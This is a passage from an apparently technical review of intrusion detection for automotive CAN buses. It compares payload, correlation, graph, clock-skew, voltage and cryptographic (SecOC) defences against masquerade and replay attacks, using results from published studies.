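A replay still leaves evidence, including a join between genuine and recorded frames at its start and another at its end. If the car was going 40 km/h during the recording and is going 100 km/h when the replay starts, the reported speed drops by 60 km/h in a single frame. A counter in the payload may also skip at the join, although a two-bit counter would continue correctly by chance one time in four. Nichelini and colleagues list counter consistency among the simple rules a detector can check. CANdito ignores counters because including them did not improve its results.

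The other is the mismatch between the replayed payloads, which were recorded earlier, and frames under other CAN IDs, which reflect current driving. A detector that models each CAN ID separately cannot compare the two.

### Why one frame is not enough

A detector that examines one frame at a time computes a score

s = f(p)

from the payload p alone. A recorded payload gets exactly the same score as it did when it was genuine. Recall therefore equals the false positive rate, just as it does when a timing-based detector faces a perfect masquerade. *CANMentor* (2026) makes the general point that single frames provide limited context, which is why detectors analyse sequences.

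A detector that compares each frame with the previous few can react to the joins between live and replayed traffic. Between joins, it compares only recorded frames, which follow each other as they did originally. A longer window includes each join for more frames, but once the window contains only recorded frames, a model of that one CAN ID has nothing to detect because the whole sequence is genuine.

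CANdito examines windows of 40 frames, and its designers tested it on replays of 25. Every window with recorded frames therefore also contained at least 15 current ones and at least one join between the two. The results measure how well the model detects these joins, but they don't show how it would perform on a replay that filled a whole window.

### Replay during steady driving

The joins are most noticeable when the car's state has changed since the recording. They nearly disappear when the car was driving steadily during the recording and is again driving steadily at about the same speed. The signals then vary only slightly around the same values, so the switch to replayed data looks like ordinary noise. Eslami, Yu and Pirani (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, using a mathematical model of a car's sideways motion. In their model,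 replayed measurements remain unnoticed only if they come from a steady state.

Such a replay is also nearly harmless as long as nothing changes, because the recorded values are close to the true ones. Longari and colleagues note in the CANdito paper that a recording made in similar conditions is harder to detect but has less effect.

A replay becomes dangerous when the situation changes while it is running. If the driver brakes, the replayed frames still report a steady 100 km/h. A detector that models only the speed frames would not flag them, since the car has often driven at that speed for long periods. But the brake signal and the wheel speeds in other frames would immediately contradict the replayed speed.

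The synthetic replays in the CANdito tests did not model this sequence of events. The researchers did not compare the car's state when each sequence was recorded with its state at the time of the attack, so the test set mixes easy and hard cases in unknown proportions. Nichelini and colleagues, who used the same kind of replay, write that it does not necessarily represent a realistic attack, because its only purpose is to evade the detector. They consider it useful for testing whether a detector can recognise a sequence that would be valid at another time.

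### Results from 2019 to 2023

The CANet paper includes an early test of detectors that examine only one signal or one CAN ID. Hanselmann and colleagues adapted two earlier designs, a network that predicts the next values under one CAN ID and an autoencoder that rebuilds the last eight values of a single signal. On SynCAN, both caught less than 2% of the false values in gradual changes and less than 3% in playback. CANet, which combines many CAN IDs, did far better.

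On recordings from a real test vehicle, the same two designs caught 58% and 49% of the false values in gradual changes, but only 13% and 8% in playback. The real test sets contained only about ten attacks of each type, compared with about 100 in SynCAN, so the exact figures are unreliable, but both designs found playback much harder to detect. Hanselmann and colleagues report that both typically flagged the first few false messages and then accepted the rest.

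CANdito came three years later and uses long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which carry forward information from earlier frames. Its designers used half as many neurons per layer as CANnolo, because the networks for several CAN IDs had overfit the training recordings. They also replaced raw bits with decoded signals. In the gradual-change test, CANdito took 0.46 milliseconds per frame, less than half as long as CANnolo but still slightly longer than the average gap between frames.

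The designers trained and tested it on ReCAN, a public set of recordings from an Alfa Romeo Giulia. They used five recordings for training, one to set the threshold, one for tuning and one for testing. A program then inserted synthetic attacks into the test recording. Each gradual change and each replay was 25 frames long. Nichelini and colleagues used the same recordings and program for CANova a year later.

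| Detector | Recall, gradual change | Recall, masquerade replay | False positive rate in the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANnolo | 73% | 55% | 1.5% |
| CANdito | 89% | 57% | 2.6–2.9% |
| CANova | 85% | 57% | 1.6% |

CANdito flagged 99.5% of the windows with random values, so gradual change and replay were both clearly harder for it to detect, and replay was much harder than gradual change. Its published scores imply a precision of about 91% on gradual change and 87% on replay. The three detectors' results differed widely on gradual change but hardly at all on replay. On replay, CANdito had slightly higher recall but about twice as many false positives as CANnolo, which had better overall scores.

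These figures are shares of windows, and a window counts as an attack even if only one of its 40 frames is false. A 25-frame attack that starts at a random point in a window fits inside that window for 16 of the 40 possible starting positions and runs into the next window for the other 24. On average, three quarters of the attack windows therefore contain only part of an attack. Some contain only the first few frames of a drift, when the value has barely moved, so a detector that misses one of these windows may still detect the attack in the next.

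Nichelini and colleagues also compared CANova's parts on particular groups of CAN IDs. For signals that are easy to predict from their latest value, the vector autoregressive model caught 81% of gradual changes and the LSTM autoencoder caught 88%. Both caught 54% of replayed payloads. The LSTM autoencoder is more complex but was no better at detecting genuine data sent at the wrong moment, which suggests that the main obstacle was missing information.

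The results were much worse for CAN IDs whose payloads rarely change. CANova checks these by counting how many bits differ between frames. This check caught 93% of the attacks with random values, but only 1.7% of the gradual changes and none of the replays. The paper lists replay among the attacks this check can detect, but its results contradict that. On the same CAN IDs, the autoencoder caught 98% of the gradual changes and 70% of the replays, but it also flagged about 30% of the normal traffic. Its training data for these IDs varied so little that it flagged almost any new sequence as an anomaly.

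### Six models on the same car

In a broader comparison, Longari and colleagues (2025) tested six payload-based models, all trained only on normal traffic. They used more than two hours of city and motorway driving data from ReCAN, selected 12 CAN IDs, and inserted synthetic attacks at least a minute apart. In the gradual-change attack, one signal moved to a random value within its range over 25 frames.

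The simplest detector is an autoencoder that examines a single frame, which the researchers included as a baseline and describe as "blind to replay attacks". The second is CANdito. The other four are predictors, which use 39 frames to predict the next one. Two use LSTM layers and two use gated recurrent units (GRUs), a lighter alternative, and each type has a short and a long version.

| Model | Gradual change: recall | Gradual change: precision | Masquerade replay: recall | Masquerade replay: precision |
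|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-frame autoencoder | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.0006 | 0.007 |
| CANdito | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Short LSTM | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Long LSTM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Short GRU | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Long GRU | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

For comparison, recall on random values was between 0.84 and 0.98. The best model missed about a fifth of the gradual-change traffic and almost two thirds of the replay traffic, although nobody had adapted either attack to that model. These figures are the baseline for the paper's main experiment, in which the researchers alter the attacks to evade the models.

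As expected from the argument above, the one-frame autoencoder caught almost no replayed payloads, and fewer than one in 100 of its alarms in that test were real. It caught 43% of the gradual-change traffic even though it cannot detect a trend, probably because the attack altered only one signal in each payload. As that signal drifted, it formed combinations with the other signals that are rare in normal driving and visible in a single frame.

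The results on injected replay suggest how much the joins matter. The four predictors had a recall of 0.54 to 0.69 on injected replay and 0.21 to 0.27 on masquerade replay. Both attacks use genuine payloads, but injection mixes them with current frames, so the values can switch back and forth many times, compared with only twice in a masquerade replay. The researchers describe recall as very low for both kinds of replay, but the predictors' recall was very low only on masquerade replay.

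Roughly two thirds of the predictors' alarms in the gradual-change test were false, as were more than four fifths in the replay test. Some of these may have been delayed reactions to real attacks. For 39 frames after an attack ends, a predictor's input still contains false frames, so it may flag genuine ones. An engineer might accept such alarms, but they count as false positives. The rows of the table are also not strictly comparable, because CANdito classifies whole windows and the other models classify single frames.

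CANdito's scores were lower than in 2022, when it caught 89% of gradual changes and 57% of replays. It may have had too little training data, because the researchers split the recordings in two to simulate attackers without access to the detector's training data. The smaller number of CAN IDs probably doesn't explain the drop, since CANdito still caught 58% of replays on a set of 12 IDs in 2022.

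Another possible explanation is that the newer gradual changes were smoother. The 2022 test included signals of only four bits, which have 16 possible values, so their smallest step is almost 7% of the range. In 2025 the signals had at least nine bits, or 512 values, and the smallest step was about 0.2%. Smoother changes cannot explain the fall in recall on replayed payloads.

All these results come from one car, and only the normal traffic is real. The researchers changed recorded payloads after the drive, so no ECU ever reacted to a false value. On the road, a false speed might cause other units to behave differently, which could give a detector more evidence or bring other signals into line with the false one. The attacks were also short. For a CAN ID that repeats every 10 milliseconds, 25 frames last a quarter of a second. An attacker who wanted to mislead a driver would have to keep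 the false value on the display for longer.

The paper's second dataset, Car Hacking, contains attacks that researchers carried out on a real vehicle through its diagnostic port. Longari and colleagues used the recordings of two attacks, one with a false engine speed and one with a false gear. All six models had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of at least 0.90 on both. Longari and colleagues suggest that whoever recorded the attacks had to keep them simple and predictable for safety. Even the one-frame autoencoder had perfect recall, so a high score on this dataset is no evidence that a detector can catch a gradual change or a replay.

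## Checking signals against one another

A false value that looks normal on its own may still contradict signals in other frames, as the drifting speed display contradicted the wheel speeds. This is the main reason to check signals against one another. A masquerade usually falsifies the frames of only one CAN ID, so the rest of the traffic still reflects what the car is doing.

### Where the argument is weak

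Some signals have few others they can be checked against. Moriano, Bridges and Iannacone (2022) point out in *Detecting CAN Masquerade Attacks with Signal Clustering Similarity* that the reverse-light signal depends on the selected gear but has little connection with anything else. The choice of test signals can hide this problem. When Hanselmann and colleagues evaluated CANet on a real vehicle, they chose 20 signals that each depended on at least one of the others. Their results on that car therefore apply to the signals for which cross-checking is most likely to work.

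Comparing signals within a single frame also offers less protection than comparing signals between frames. If one frame carries all four wheel speeds, an attacker who replaces it controls all four values and can keep them consistent, so signals from separate ECUs provide a better check.

The most serious objection to checking signals against one another is that an attacker may change linked signals together. Many papers exclude this case by assumption. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed, 2026), for example, assumes that the attacker does not control every ECU at once and cannot perfectly reproduce the relations between signals in real traffic.

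Most of the papers measure success by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack window gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, a high value doesn't guarantee good recall at the very low false positive rates that a car needs.

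### CANet: one memory for each CAN ID

Each CAN frame updates only a few signals, and frames with different CAN IDs arrive at different rates, so the traffic is awkward to feed into a standard neural network. CANet therefore gives every CAN ID its own LSTM network. When a frame arrives, the LSTM for its ID processes the frame's signals and updates that ID's section of a shared list of numbers. The other sections stay unchanged, so the list always describes the latest known state of the whole car. Further layers use the entire list to reconstruct the signals of every CAN ID, and CANet compares this reconstruction with the values in the new frame.

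For N signals, the shared list has N·h numbers, where h sets the network's capacity. The next three layers have N·h/2, N − 1 and N units, and the last one outputs the reconstructed signal values. With 20 signals and h = 5, the list has 100 numbers and the layers have 50, 19 and 20 units. The layer of 19 is one unit too small to carry each signal separately, which encourages the network to use the relations between signals.

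Each signal has its own threshold, set at the 99.99th percentile of its squared errors on clean traffic. CANet raises an alarm whenever the latest squared error for any signal exceeds that signal's threshold. With 20 signals, false alarms could occur up to 0.2% of the time in normal driving, and this limit rises with each signal added. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that a detector in a real vehicle would need to avoid false positives completely. They also left out periods when the car was being started or switched off, when the usual relations between signals may not apply.

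### CANShield: signals as the rows of an image

*CANShield* (Shahriar, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) turns the traffic into a kind of image, in which each row is a signal and each column is a moment in time. When a frame arrives, CANShield adds a column with the new values and copies all the other signals from the previous column. It places strongly correlated signals in neighbouring rows because its neural network uses small filters that cover only a few adjacent rows at once.

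Three autoencoders take different versions of the image as input. Each version has 50 columns, but the first uses every frame, the second every fifth and the third every tenth, so they span 50, 250 and 500 frames. This lets small networks cover both fast and slow changes.

CANShield then converts the reconstruction errors into an anomaly score in stages:

1. It marks every cell whose error is above the 95th percentile for that signal in normal traffic.
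2. It flags a signal if its row contains more marked cells than 99% of normal rows do.
3. It calculates the share of signals flagged by each autoencoder and averages the three shares.

This method measures how long an error stays above the limit, regardless of how far above it is. A small error that lasts can therefore count as much as a large one, whereas CANdito squares errors, so large ones dominate.

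Shahriar and colleagues compared CANShield with CANet on SynCAN:

| SynCAN attack | CANet AUC | CANShield AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| Suspension | 0.882 | 0.985 |
| Plateau | 0.983 | 0.960 |
| Gradual change | 0.936 | 0.870 |
| Playback | 0.974 | 0.948 |

CANShield detected flooding and suspension better than CANet did, but simple timing rules can also catch those attacks. CANet was better on all three masquerades. Of the three, both detectors performed worst on gradual change. CANShield took up to a couple of seconds to detect some of the SynCAN attacks, which typically last two to four seconds, so much of an attack could be over before the alarm.

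CANShield had an AUC of about 1.00 for every masquerade attack in ROAD. ROAD contains hundreds of signals, too many for one model, so Shahriar and colleagues selected the signals that the attacks falsify and added two closely correlated signals for each. A manufacturer wouldn't have this advantage, because it would have to choose which signals to monitor without knowing what an attacker will target. The paper also gives no result for CANet on ROAD, so it doesn't show whether a simpler detector would have done as well on these conspicuous attacks.

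### Comparing clusters of signals

CANet and CANShield leave a neural network to discover the links. Moriano, Bridges and Iannacone measured them directly with the Pearson correlation, which for two signals x and y is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 if the signals rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls as the other rises, and near 0 if they have no linear relation. Correlation ignores constant errors. A speedometer that always reads 10 km/h too high still has a correlation of 1 with the true speed. If a signal doesn't change at all, the formula divides by zero and r is undefined.

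The method works on complete recordings. It resamples all signals to ten values a second, discards the constant ones and calculates the correlation r for every pair. A clustering algorithm then starts with each signal in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. The wheel speeds and the speedometer, for example, should end up on neighbouring branches. The method compares the trees from two recordings using a similarity score between 0 and 1.

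The 12 normal recordings in ROAD give 66 pairs, whose scores show how much the tree varies in ordinary driving. The researchers then compared the attack recordings with the normal ones and used a statistical test to decide whether the scores differed. The number of masquerade types detected depended on how the algorithm measured the distance between groups. Of four common rules for measuring it, one detected all five types, one detected four, and the other two detected three each.

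The researchers tested the best rule by holding back three normal recordings at a time, in all 220 possible combinations. Recall was 100% for the correlated-signal, maximum-speedometer and reverse-light-off attacks, and about 93% for the other two. Precision was 87% to 88%, and the false positive rate was 13.6%. The precision figures are for equal numbers of attacked and normal test cases, and would be far lower if attacks were rare. The results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the rule using the same attacks.

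Moriano and colleagues explain the differences between attacks by how many links between signals each one breaks. False wheel speeds disturb four closely related signals and their links with many others, while a false reverse light disturbs very few links. This supports the main argument, but the method can be used only after the drive, and the paper doesn't compare it with any other detector.

### Four online detectors on ROAD

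A car needs a decision within seconds, before a complete recording is available. Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Online IDS for Masquerade Attacks in CAN*, tested four correlation-based detectors on windows of between half a second and four seconds. None of them uses deep learning:

- **Distribution:** compares the overall spread of correlations in the window with the spread in normal driving. It ignores which pair of signals has which correlation.
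- **Ranking:** checks whether the pairs with the highest correlations in normal driving still have the highest ones in the window.
- **Outlying pair:** groups the signals in the window and looks for a pair whose correlation is unusual for its group. Ganesan and colleagues proposed this method in 2017.
- **Cluster tree:** applies the 2022 method to each window.

The table gives each detector's average AUC over all combinations of window length and step.

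| ROAD masquerade | Distribution | Ranking | Outlying pair | Cluster tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated signal | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Maximum coolant temperature | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Maximum speedometer | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Reverse light off | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Reverse light on | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

No detector was effective on every attack. Each performed best on at least one attack, but the highest average in the table is 0.71. More than half of the averages are below 0.5, which means the detector usually gave normal windows higher anomaly scores than attack windows.

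The cluster tree scored only 0.35 on the correlated-signal attack, although the 2022 test on complete recordings detected that attack every time. Moriano and colleagues suspect that short windows miss the attack's longer-term effects. In half a second of steady driving, most signals hardly change, so their correlations largely reflect noise. The training data may also have lowered the score, because the detectors learned normal behaviour from an hour of driving on roads, while the attacks took place on a dynamometer, where the relations between signals may differ.

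The researchers also tried other settings for the cluster tree at the window length and step where it had done worst. Its AUC on the correlated-signal attack rose from 0.15 to 0.84, but they used the attack recordings to find those settings. For the reverse-light-off attack, the best setting they found was slightly worse than the original.

The individual coolant results mean very little. With four-second windows, the cluster tree had an AUC of 1.00 when a new window started every 4 seconds and 0.00 when one started every 3.8 seconds. The 26-second recording yields only about six such windows, so one or two can determine the result.

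### Graphs of message order

Graph methods combine the order in which CAN IDs appear with information about their signals. PhantoMasq, the detector in *Phantom of the Masquerade*, divides the traffic into windows of 50 to 400 frames and builds a graph of each one. Every CAN ID is a node, and an arrow connects it to each ID that directly follows it on the bus. The arrow's weight is the number of times the second ID directly follows the first. Each node also carries the mean and standard deviation of its ID's signals during the window.

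A neural network with two graph layers then classifies the window as "normal" or "attack". Each layer combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, and the network bases its classification on the average of the results over all nodes. Unlike the clustering methods, it learns from labelled attacks. Ameen and colleagues trained it on the first 70% of each phase of each attack recording and tested it on the rest.

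| ROAD masquerade | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Correlated signal | 0.999 |
| Maximum speedometer | 0.988 |
| Reverse light off | 0.913 |
| Reverse light on | 0.888 |
| Maximum coolant temperature | 0.831 |

The speedometer and reverse-light attacks falsify frames with the same CAN ID at the same rate, so the gap between them reflects the size of the change. The speedometer attack sets a whole byte to its maximum, while the reverse-light attacks change a single bit.

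The coolant attack also sets a byte to its maximum, but the frames that carry it arrive only ten times a second. The shortest windows cover about 21 milliseconds, and 78% of those within the attack contain no coolant frame. Precision was also poor despite the average AUC of 0.831. Averaged over different levels of recall, it was only 0.218 for this attack, compared with 0.054 for random guessing.

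These results are weaker evidence for checking signals against one another than they may seem. An arrow in the graph means only that one CAN ID follows another on the bus, so their signals may be physically unrelated, and a masquerade doesn't change that order. The network could detect a speedometer stuck at its maximum from that signal's mean and standard deviation alone, and the paper includes no test of how much the graph adds. Ameen and colleagues themselves warn that attacks with extreme values may make a detector look better than it would against attacks with plausible values.

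A 2024 method by Marfo and colleagues uses graphs similar to PhantoMasq's but converts them into lists of numbers before a separate classifier labels them. On four of the five attacks, PhantoMasq's worst result was better than the older method's best. On the fifth, the coolant attack, the older method's results ranged from 0.24 to 0.97, and PhantoMasq's from 0.73 to 0.89.

However, the comparison used windows of at most 0.18 seconds, while Marfo and colleagues designed their method mainly for windows of 2 to 15 seconds, where they reported AUCs of 0.86 to 0.99. They also split overlapping windows at random between training and testing, so the same frames could appear in both. Ameen and colleagues split the recordings before cutting them into windows, which avoids this problem.

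### CANMentor's results on masquerades

*CANMentor* uses a small neural network in the vehicle that learns from labelled attacks. The network takes in the raw bits and arrival times of 64 consecutive frames, without decoding signals or explicitly checking the relations between them. When its confidence is low, it sends an altered copy of the data to a large language model in the cloud, and it later retrains on the larger model's outputs.

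The designers divided the training data from ROAD unevenly among five simulated vehicles, so that some had hardly any examples of certain attacks. One vehicle had only two training windows with the coolant masquerade and caught 0.6% of that attack in testing. After retraining, it caught between 73% and 90%, depending on which of three language models was used. Another vehicle had few examples of normal traffic and mistook 73% of normal windows for attacks. Retraining reduced this to about 6%, which would still be far too high for a car on the road.

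Every vehicle evaluated after retraining detected all windows of the correlated-signal masquerade, both before and after the cloud model helped. These scores show that a small network can recognise an attack when it has enough examples. They are weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar masquerades, because the training and test windows came from different parts of the same recordings. The coolant results are also based on very little data, since ROAD contains only 43 false coolant frames, compared with 11,694 for the speedometer.

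### When linked signals change together

In *Supporting CAN Bus Anomaly Detection with Correlation Data*, Koltai, Gazdag and Ács (2024) respond to the objection that an attacker could falsify linked signals together. They argue that preserving the normal correlations while doing so could be prohibitively difficult. Their detector also predicts how the signals should change over time, so it may catch false values that agree with each other but don't follow from what the car was doing a moment earlier.

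The detector combines forecasting with correlation in three steps. It first sorts 20 signals into nine groups according to their correlations. For each group, a neural network uses about three seconds of traffic to predict the next value of every signal in the group. The detector then calculates the average squared error across the group:

e(t) = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ(t) − yᵢ(t))²

Here n is the number of signals in the group, and ŷᵢ(t) and yᵢ(t) are the predicted and received values of signal i. If an attacker falsifies one signal, the predictions for the other signals may also become wrong, because the network uses every signal in the group as input. The detector averages e(t) over 200 predictions, or about a third of a second, so that small errors can add up. It raises an alarm when this average is more than three standard deviations above its normal mean.

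The researchers tested the detector on 67 recordings with attacks and nine without, all from the same type of car. They compared it with a version that had a separate network for each signal. They prepared the data the same way for both, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence of what grouping signals contributes.

| Attack | Recall, separate signals | Recall, grouped signals | Attacks detected, separate | Attacks detected, grouped |
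|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decrease | 0.34 | 0.73 | 45% | 95% |
| Gradual increase | 0.13 | 0.71 | 43% | 96% |
| Constant value | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0% | 80% |
| Replay | 0.03 | 0.65 | 55% | 100% |
| Fixed offset, up or down | 0.04 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| "Delta" (a chosen value added) | 0.01 | 0.87 | 100% | 88% |
| Random values | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Overall, grouping raised recall from 24% to 83% and precision from 30% to 80%. In one attack that gradually lowered a signal's value, the separate networks raised an alarm only when the attack ended and the signal jumped back to its true value, while the grouped version reacted during the drift. In a replay attack, both versions detected the start, but only the grouped one kept flagging it.

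The grouped detector still missed a fifth of the attacks that held a signal at a constant value and 12% of the "delta" attacks. Its false positive rate on the normal recordings was 2%. Koltai and colleagues expected about 99.7% of normal scores to lie within three standard deviations, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.3%, so the measured rate was roughly seven times higher than expected.

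Recall is more informative here than the share of attacks detected, because an attack counts as detected if even one frame is flagged. The separate networks flagged only 4% of the false frames in the fixed-offset attacks and 2% of normal frames, yet the table shows that they detected every attack. Some of those detections could be false alarms that happened to occur during an attack.

Each attack in the tests falsified only one signal, so the tests do not show whether the detector would catch coordinated changes. Koltai and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew the groups and the normal behaviour of their signals might be able to change a whole group undetected. They consider this unlikely in practice, especially if the groups are large, but the groups in their own detector average only about two signals.

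## Identifying the sender by clock, voltage or cryptography

A detector can also check which unit sent a frame instead of whether its contents look normal. A frame is false if it did not come from the unit assigned its CAN ID, however plausible its values are. Checking the sender would expose even a perfectly timed replay of genuine payloads. The detector can infer the sender from physical traits, or the sender can prove its identity with a secret key.

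### Clock skew

Each ECU schedules its periodic frames with its own quartz clock, and every clock runs slightly fast or slow. This error, called clock skew, is measured in parts per million (ppm). If an ECU's clock is 100 ppm slow, it sends frames scheduled for every 10 milliseconds every 10.001 milliseconds instead, and after 1,000 seconds it is a tenth of a second behind. CAN does not synchronise the clocks, so nothing corrects the drift.

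Cho and Shin used this drift as a fingerprint in their detector, CIDS. Frames carry no record of when they were sent, so CIDS relies on arrival times. It takes the frames of one CAN ID in groups of 20, measures how far each group has strayed from the expected schedule, and adds the result to a running total:

O[k] = S[k]·t[k] + e[k]

Here O[k] is the total after k groups, t[k] is the elapsed time, S[k] is the estimated skew, and e[k] is the remaining error. While the same unit keeps sending, the total follows a straight line and the error stays near zero. If another unit takes over, the slope changes and the errors all start to fall on one side of the line. The cumulative sum of these errors then triggers an alarm.

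In a Honda Accord, the four units that Cho and Shin examined had clock skews between 78 and 266 ppm. Two units in a Toyota Camry had much closer skews, 334 and 345 ppm. For such cases, CIDS has an optional second check that compares two CAN IDs sent by the same unit. The small timing fluctuations of the two IDs should rise and fall together, but stop doing so if another unit takes over one of the IDs.

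Cho and Shin tested CIDS on 300 perfectly timed masquerades built from half an hour of the Accord's traffic. CIDS caught all of them with a false positive rate of 0.055%, and the second check removed the false positives. Without that check, the Accord's traffic would produce about 124 false alarms an hour if the rate applies to each group of 20 frames. CIDS cannot fingerprint a unit from frames without a regular schedule.

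### Evidence that clock skew can be imitated

Cho and Shin considered an attacker who matched the genuine unit's clock skew, and argued that the second check would still expose the change of sender. But CIDS measures only arrival times, and software controls when a unit transmits, even though the unit's clock is physical.

Sagong, Ying and colleagues showed in *Cloaking the Clock* (2017) that an attacker who can silence the genuine sender and fully control another unit can emulate the genuine sender's clock skew. This deceived CIDS in every trial, on a test bench and on a real car. They also proposed a stricter detector that uses the definition of skew from the Network Time Protocol, a standard for synchronising computer clocks. This corrected a flaw in CIDS, whose skew estimates changed with the number of frames in a group. For one CAN ID in the Camry, the estimate fell from 273 to 151 ppm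 when the group size rose from 20 frames to 30.

Sagong and colleagues also measured how much timing error an attacker could make without being detected. On the car, the stricter detector tolerated roughly 200 times less timing error than CIDS, and its tolerance shrank further as the attack went on. The emulation was still accurate enough to evade it.

The second check did little to help either detector. It was unsuitable for 81% of the pairs of CAN IDs from the same unit, because their correlation was below 0.6. On a suitable pair, with the strictest threshold that caused no false alarms, the check missed 89% of attacks when it used CIDS's calculation and 80% when it used the new one. The car was parked during these tests, and the researchers joined recordings of genuine and false frames to simulate a perfectly timed changeover, which is harder to detect than a poorly timed one.

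*Shape of the Cloak* (Ying, Sagong and colleagues, 2018) followed with a formal analysis under the same assumptions about the attacker. Its model predicts how often the emulation will succeed against a given detector on a given bus, with an average error of at most 3.0% for CIDS and 5.7% for the stricter detector. A designer could use the model to compare detector settings, but clock skew still doesn't prove a sender's identity.

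### Voltage fingerprints

Voltage looks harder to fake. A CAN unit signals a 0 by creating a difference of about 2 volts between the bus's two wires, and the exact voltage depends on the unit's transceiver, the chip that drives the wires. Even units of the same model from the same production batch differ slightly.

A voltage-based detector samples the bus voltage while a frame is being sent and reduces the samples to a few features, such as their mean and variance. A classifier trained on frames from each unit then predicts the sender. If the prediction doesn't match the unit that the CAN ID belongs to, the detector raises an alarm. Most designs can identify the sender from a single frame, so they don't need frames to follow a regular schedule.

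Voltage-based detectors need extra hardware. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025), a survey, says that they require high-precision oscilloscopes. But the hardware needed varies widely, since published designs take from 50,000 to 2.5 billion samples a second. A related method compares when a signal reaches each end of the bus, and Serag and colleagues report that it can locate the sender to within 10 centimetres.

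In *CAN-LOC*, Levy, Shabtai and colleagues state the usual assumption that the signals of existing ECUs "cannot be cloned", because they come from the physical properties of the transceivers and wiring. An attacker who takes over an ECU's software can choose when it transmits but cannot redesign its circuits.

Fingerprinting is vulnerable because the fingerprints change. One detector tolerated temperature changes of only 6 °C, and another became unreliable beyond 10 °C. Ageing and firmware updates also alter the fingerprints, so most designs retrain regularly, which lets an attacker try to corrupt what they learn.

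Bhatia, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *Evading Voltage-Based Intrusion Detection on Automotive CAN* (2021). Two compromised units working together could distort the fingerprint that a detector learned for a third, then pass off false frames as that unit's in at least 90% of attempts. The tests covered two detectors and included three buses in two real cars. The attack works only on detectors that retrain. A design called SIMPLE, which corrects for temperature and supply voltage, would withstand the attack if it never had to retrain, but Bhatia and colleagues doubt that any model can account for everything that changes a fingerprint.

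In this attack, the two units changed the detector's record of the third unit without changing their own circuits, so the assumption about cloning still holds in a narrow sense.

As a defence, Bhatia and colleagues proposed RAID, in which every unit adds 18 random bits to its CAN IDs while the detector retrains, so the attackers can no longer predict the frames they need to interfere with. RAID cut the attack's success rate against one of the detectors to zero. It also raised the load on the three buses by 7 to 13 percentage points, but only during retraining.

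Levy and colleagues' system checks the wiring for added or replaced devices when the car starts, then identifies senders with a detector designed to retrain safely. On a moving Honda Civic, it identified the sender correctly 99.8% of the time. If that figure applies to single frames, the system would still make five errors a second on a bus carrying 2,500 frames a second. The start-up check looks for new hardware, so it would not reveal two of the car's own units that an attacker had compromised remotely.

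### Message authentication

Cryptography replaces the physical trait with a secret. The main standard for cars is Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) has the sender attach a message authentication code (MAC), a tag calculated from the message and a secret key:

tag = MAC(K, i, p, c)

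K is the key, i identifies the message, p is the payload and c is a freshness value, usually a counter that increases with every message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. A unit without the key cannot produce a valid tag for a false value, however well it imitates the genuine sender's timing.

The freshness value stops replays. A recorded frame still carries a valid tag, so the receiver would accept it if the MAC didn't cover a counter. Including a counter means the receiver checks the tag against a newer value, and the old tag fails verification.

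In *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026) tested replay protection on CAN FD, a newer version of CAN with payloads of up to 64 bytes. They recorded torque commands for motorway driving and replayed them during braking. An unprotected receiver obeyed every replayed command, while a protected one rejected them all and still accepted every genuine command. This was a bench test with both units on one circuit board, but the result follows from the design and does not depend on a model of normal driving.

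Their design uses 18 bytes of each frame for security, more than twice the payload of a classical CAN frame. To fit the tag and counter in a classical frame, one SecOC profile shortens the tag to 24 bits and sends only 8 bits of the counter, leaving 4 of the 8 bytes for data. Four 16-bit wheel speeds, which normally fill one frame, would then need two. A random guess at a 24-bit tag succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts. AUTOSAR notes that the US standards institute NIST considers tags of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing, but a 64-bit tag would leave no room for data in a classical CAN frame.

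Calculating the tags also takes time. On an Arduino Uno, a small hobbyist board, Bhatia and colleagues measured between 0.5 and 8.6 milliseconds per message, depending on the algorithm. That is a long time for a unit that sends a frame every 10 milliseconds. Dedicated hardware removes most of this delay. In simulation, Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's circuit added about 1.3 microseconds per frame for the sender and receiver together.

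The counter has to survive a restart, or old messages would become valid again. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha store an upper limit for it in permanent memory, and a receiver that restarts may reject up to 1,536 genuine frames before it accepts one. For a signal sent every 10 milliseconds, that is up to about 15 seconds without data. Saving the limit more often would reduce the loss to 24 frames but wear out the memory sooner.

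Serag and colleagues consider key management the more fundamental problem. Every unit on the bus may need to read a message, so the simplest arrangement is for a group of units to share one key. But then any compromised member can impersonate all the others. Separate keys for each pair of units avoid this, but require sending the same message several times. Digital signatures would let receivers check a message without being able to forge one, but they need more computing power and, according to AUTOSAR, cannot be shortened. A central monitor that shares a different key with each unit is a workable compromise, but to stop false frames as well as detect them, it must be able to destroy them in transit.

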